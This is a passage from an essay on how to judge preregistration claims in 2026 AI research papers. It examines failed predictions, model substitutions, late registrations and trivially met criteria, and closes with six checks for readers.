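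The paper's timeline separates the three registered items from the unregistered claim-by-claim predictions, which the researcher computed afterwards. Without it, a reader could easily mistake the version of the theory that fits the results for the original. The researcher kept the registered items locally as hashed files, which is weak evidence of when they were written, though few people would backdate a prediction that failed.

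The list of predictions in *From Plato to Aristotle* changes how a reader should see the paper's most striking number. The paper is about whether AI models represent the same images and captions in similar ways. Earlier researchers had found that bigger language models look more like vision models, but that correcting one similarity measure for chance agreement largely removed this trend. The paper argues that the trend can disappear because of how researchers apply the correction. For LLaMA-1, an older family of language models, the correction changed the trend with size from a clear rise (0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1) to a clear fall (−0.85).

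The researchers tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1. Three sizes can be ordered in six ways, so the p-value could not have been below 1/6. They also registered a test on Pythia, a family with seven sizes, where a significant result was possible. They predicted that the correction would lower the trend by at least 0.10, but the trend fell by only 0.034 (p = 0.32). Without a registered plan, a team could have published the LLaMA-1 result and left out the Pythia one.

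The theory did better at the narrower task of predicting the size of the correction, and the researchers' forecasts were roughly right for all seven Pythia models. So the failed test suggests that the correction works as they thought but matters much less in some model families than in others.

The appendix lists every registered prediction, with the failures in bold, followed by twelve deviations and seven design errors. One error was a prediction that went beyond the theorem it was meant to test, so its failure does not count against the theorem. Authors can abuse that excuse, but here readers can check it by comparing the prediction with the theorem. In another case, a registered rule returned the verdict "genuine global loss" although the trend had not been lost. The researchers reported the verdict and said that its name was false.

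Two other 2026 papers had even less success with their original hypotheses. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how language models respond to misleading persuasion, hypothesized that a measurement inside the model would predict its accuracy after persuasion better than its stated confidence did. The advantage was small, and the confidence interval included zero. The paper also hypothesized that stated confidence would rise, but it fell. It reports both failures and labels everything else exploratory, apart from two later preregistered studies. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), which examines the internal geometry of Google's Gemma model, found the opposite of what it set out to show. It judged each prediction by where the confidence interval fell relative to a threshold fixed beforehand, and left the prediction undecided if the comparison was impossible. That makes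 it hard to suspect anyone of steering the analysis, although the measurement could still be bad.

### A check that passed in the pilot and failed in the study

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) placed ten language-model agents in a simulated residential facility where events became steadily more coercive. Some agents received an instruction to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. Fukui used keyword counts to build an index of "collective pathology". As more agents received the instruction, the index fell in English but rose in Japanese, and Fukui calls the rise "alignment backfire".

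The abstract describes four preregistered studies, but according to the methods section, the first study, which produced this reversal, was exploratory and unregistered. A small pilot had suggested four hypotheses for it, and the main experiment confirmed none of them. Fukui registered the other three studies on the Open Science Framework (OSF). The first three studies used Llama 3.3. In the fourth, neither of two other models showed a rise in Japanese, so the headline effect may be specific to Llama 3.3.

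That fourth study also changed models twice. The provider withdrew the planned version of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, and the first replacement failed a pilot check that required agents with the instruction to use more than 1.2 times as many protective words as agents without it. Fukui then chose a third version, which passed, and recorded both substitutions on OSF before the main runs.

The first substitution was forced and did not favour any result, but the second made success easier because it removed a model on which the instruction did not seem to work. Removing such a model can be reasonable, since an instruction that has no effect on a model cannot test anything, but the findings then apply only to models that the instruction affects.

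The pilot had only three runs per condition, so a model could pass the check by chance and fail it later. In the main experiment, the chosen Qwen model and GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that had also passed the pilot, both failed the check in both languages, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.17. Fukui reported the failure and kept all the data, but interpreted the failure as a finding that these models comply with the instruction in some other way. Fukui concedes that the instruction may not have influenced them. The index did fall significantly for GPT-4o-mini in English, which suggests some effect. But if a failed check is also taken as evidence that the instruction works, only differently, then no result of the check could show that it doesn't work. Fukui should have stated in the plan what a failed check would mean.

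The third study tested a remedy, an instruction to address people by name. In the study's first phase, the data supported none of the registered hypotheses about the index. The paper concludes that the remedy was actively harmful, but the registered comparison with the standard instruction in Japanese was inconclusive, with an estimated effect of 0.33 and an interval from −0.41 to 1.16. The finding Fukui considers most important concerned a different index, which none of the hypotheses covered.

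Readers can see from the registrations that one model was a third choice, that the check had a pass mark, and that the remedy was expected to help. Without them, Fukui could have named only the two final models, left out the check, and presented the remedy's harm as the expected result.

### Six checks for a reader or reviewer

1. Find the plan. The link should lead to the frozen version without a request to the authors. The researchers behind *From Plato to Aristotle* have a public repository but are withholding ten frozen files for now, so outsiders can't check those.
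2. Compare the dates, separately for each study. The plan should be older than the first data in the analysis, which may be older than the date on which the authors say the main collection began.
3. Match each registered outcome to a reported one. The measure, the test and the pass mark should all be the same, or the authors should explain the difference.
4. Count the missing outcomes. *LawKAN* (2026), a study of network layers with a mathematical law built in, lists 130 predictions, of which 83 met their mark, 14 got only the direction right and 29 failed. That leaves four to look for. They include one that the researchers withdrew and one whose condition never arose.
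5. Look for the pilot history, including how many prompts, models and measures the authors tried. The model-merging team disclosed that it had written six of its predictions after seeing two pilot results, before a sweep of 1,296.
6. Write down a result that would have counted against the main hypothesis. If that proves impossible, the registration offers very little protection.

The third and fourth checks take the longest, and authors can make them much easier by publishing one table of all their predictions and outcomes.

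### Registrations that protect very little

Researchers can register a hypothesis after seeing some of the data even if every date they report is accurate. Fukui registered the second study at 12:30 p.m. on 21 February 2026, 17 minutes before its second stage of data collection. That was early enough for the second stage, but the main analysis covered all 1,174 runs, including first-stage runs that Fukui had already analysed.

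One registered hypothesis was that the instruction's effect on agents in different languages would correlate with how readily people in the corresponding countries accept unequal power. It would count as supported if the correlation was above 0.3. Fukui had already seen 0.56 for a closely related measure in the first stage. The final correlation was 0.47 (p = 0.064), and Fukui describes the hypothesis as "supported by criterion". With 16 languages and no real relationship, a correlation above 0.3 would occur about 13% of the time. A test on the second stage alone, with the usual 5% threshold, would have been much more convincing.

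Many trivial predictions can also obscure the failure of an important one. If a team registers 19 near-certainties and one real test of its theory, and the real test fails, it can truthfully write that 95% of its predictions held. Readers can learn little from the 83 successes in *LawKAN* until they know which entries support the main claim, especially as some count as met because a registered alternative outcome occurred. One of the model-merging team's seven successful predictions was that all its numerical checks would pass, which is a test of the software.

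Predictions with precise thresholds can be just as easy to meet. *From Plato to Aristotle* uses a rule with three conditions to decide whether one measure of similarity mostly repeats another. One condition requires links of a certain type to make up at least 70% of those that two models share, but they already make up at least 82% of each language model's links. Another requires two scores to differ by no more than 0.03, but both lie between 0.02 and 0.05. The researchers admit that these two conditions hold "nearly automatically". In Fukui's second study, one result could not have failed, because Fukui sorted the languages by whether the index rose or fell and then reported that the two groups did not overlap (p < 0.001).

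Sometimes readers cannot find a plan because the link is dead, the entry is still private, or the authors registered a different study. The retracted paper on rigour had this problem with its pilot studies. Readers should treat such a study as unregistered until someone produces the plan.

Authors also use "registered" for a private file. The predictions in *LawKAN* come from the researchers' internal experiment log, which they published with the paper. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses the word more carefully, reporting ten hypotheses "registered internally", of which two succeeded, six failed, one partly succeeded and one was still waiting for a test. The paper states that its credibility rests on complete reporting, not on a third party's record. But readers have only the authors' word that there were ten. The six failures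 make that easier to believe, since someone removing hypotheses from the list would presumably have removed the failures first. "Written down in advance" would describe such a record more accurately than "preregistered", which readers will take to mean that somebody else can confirm the date.
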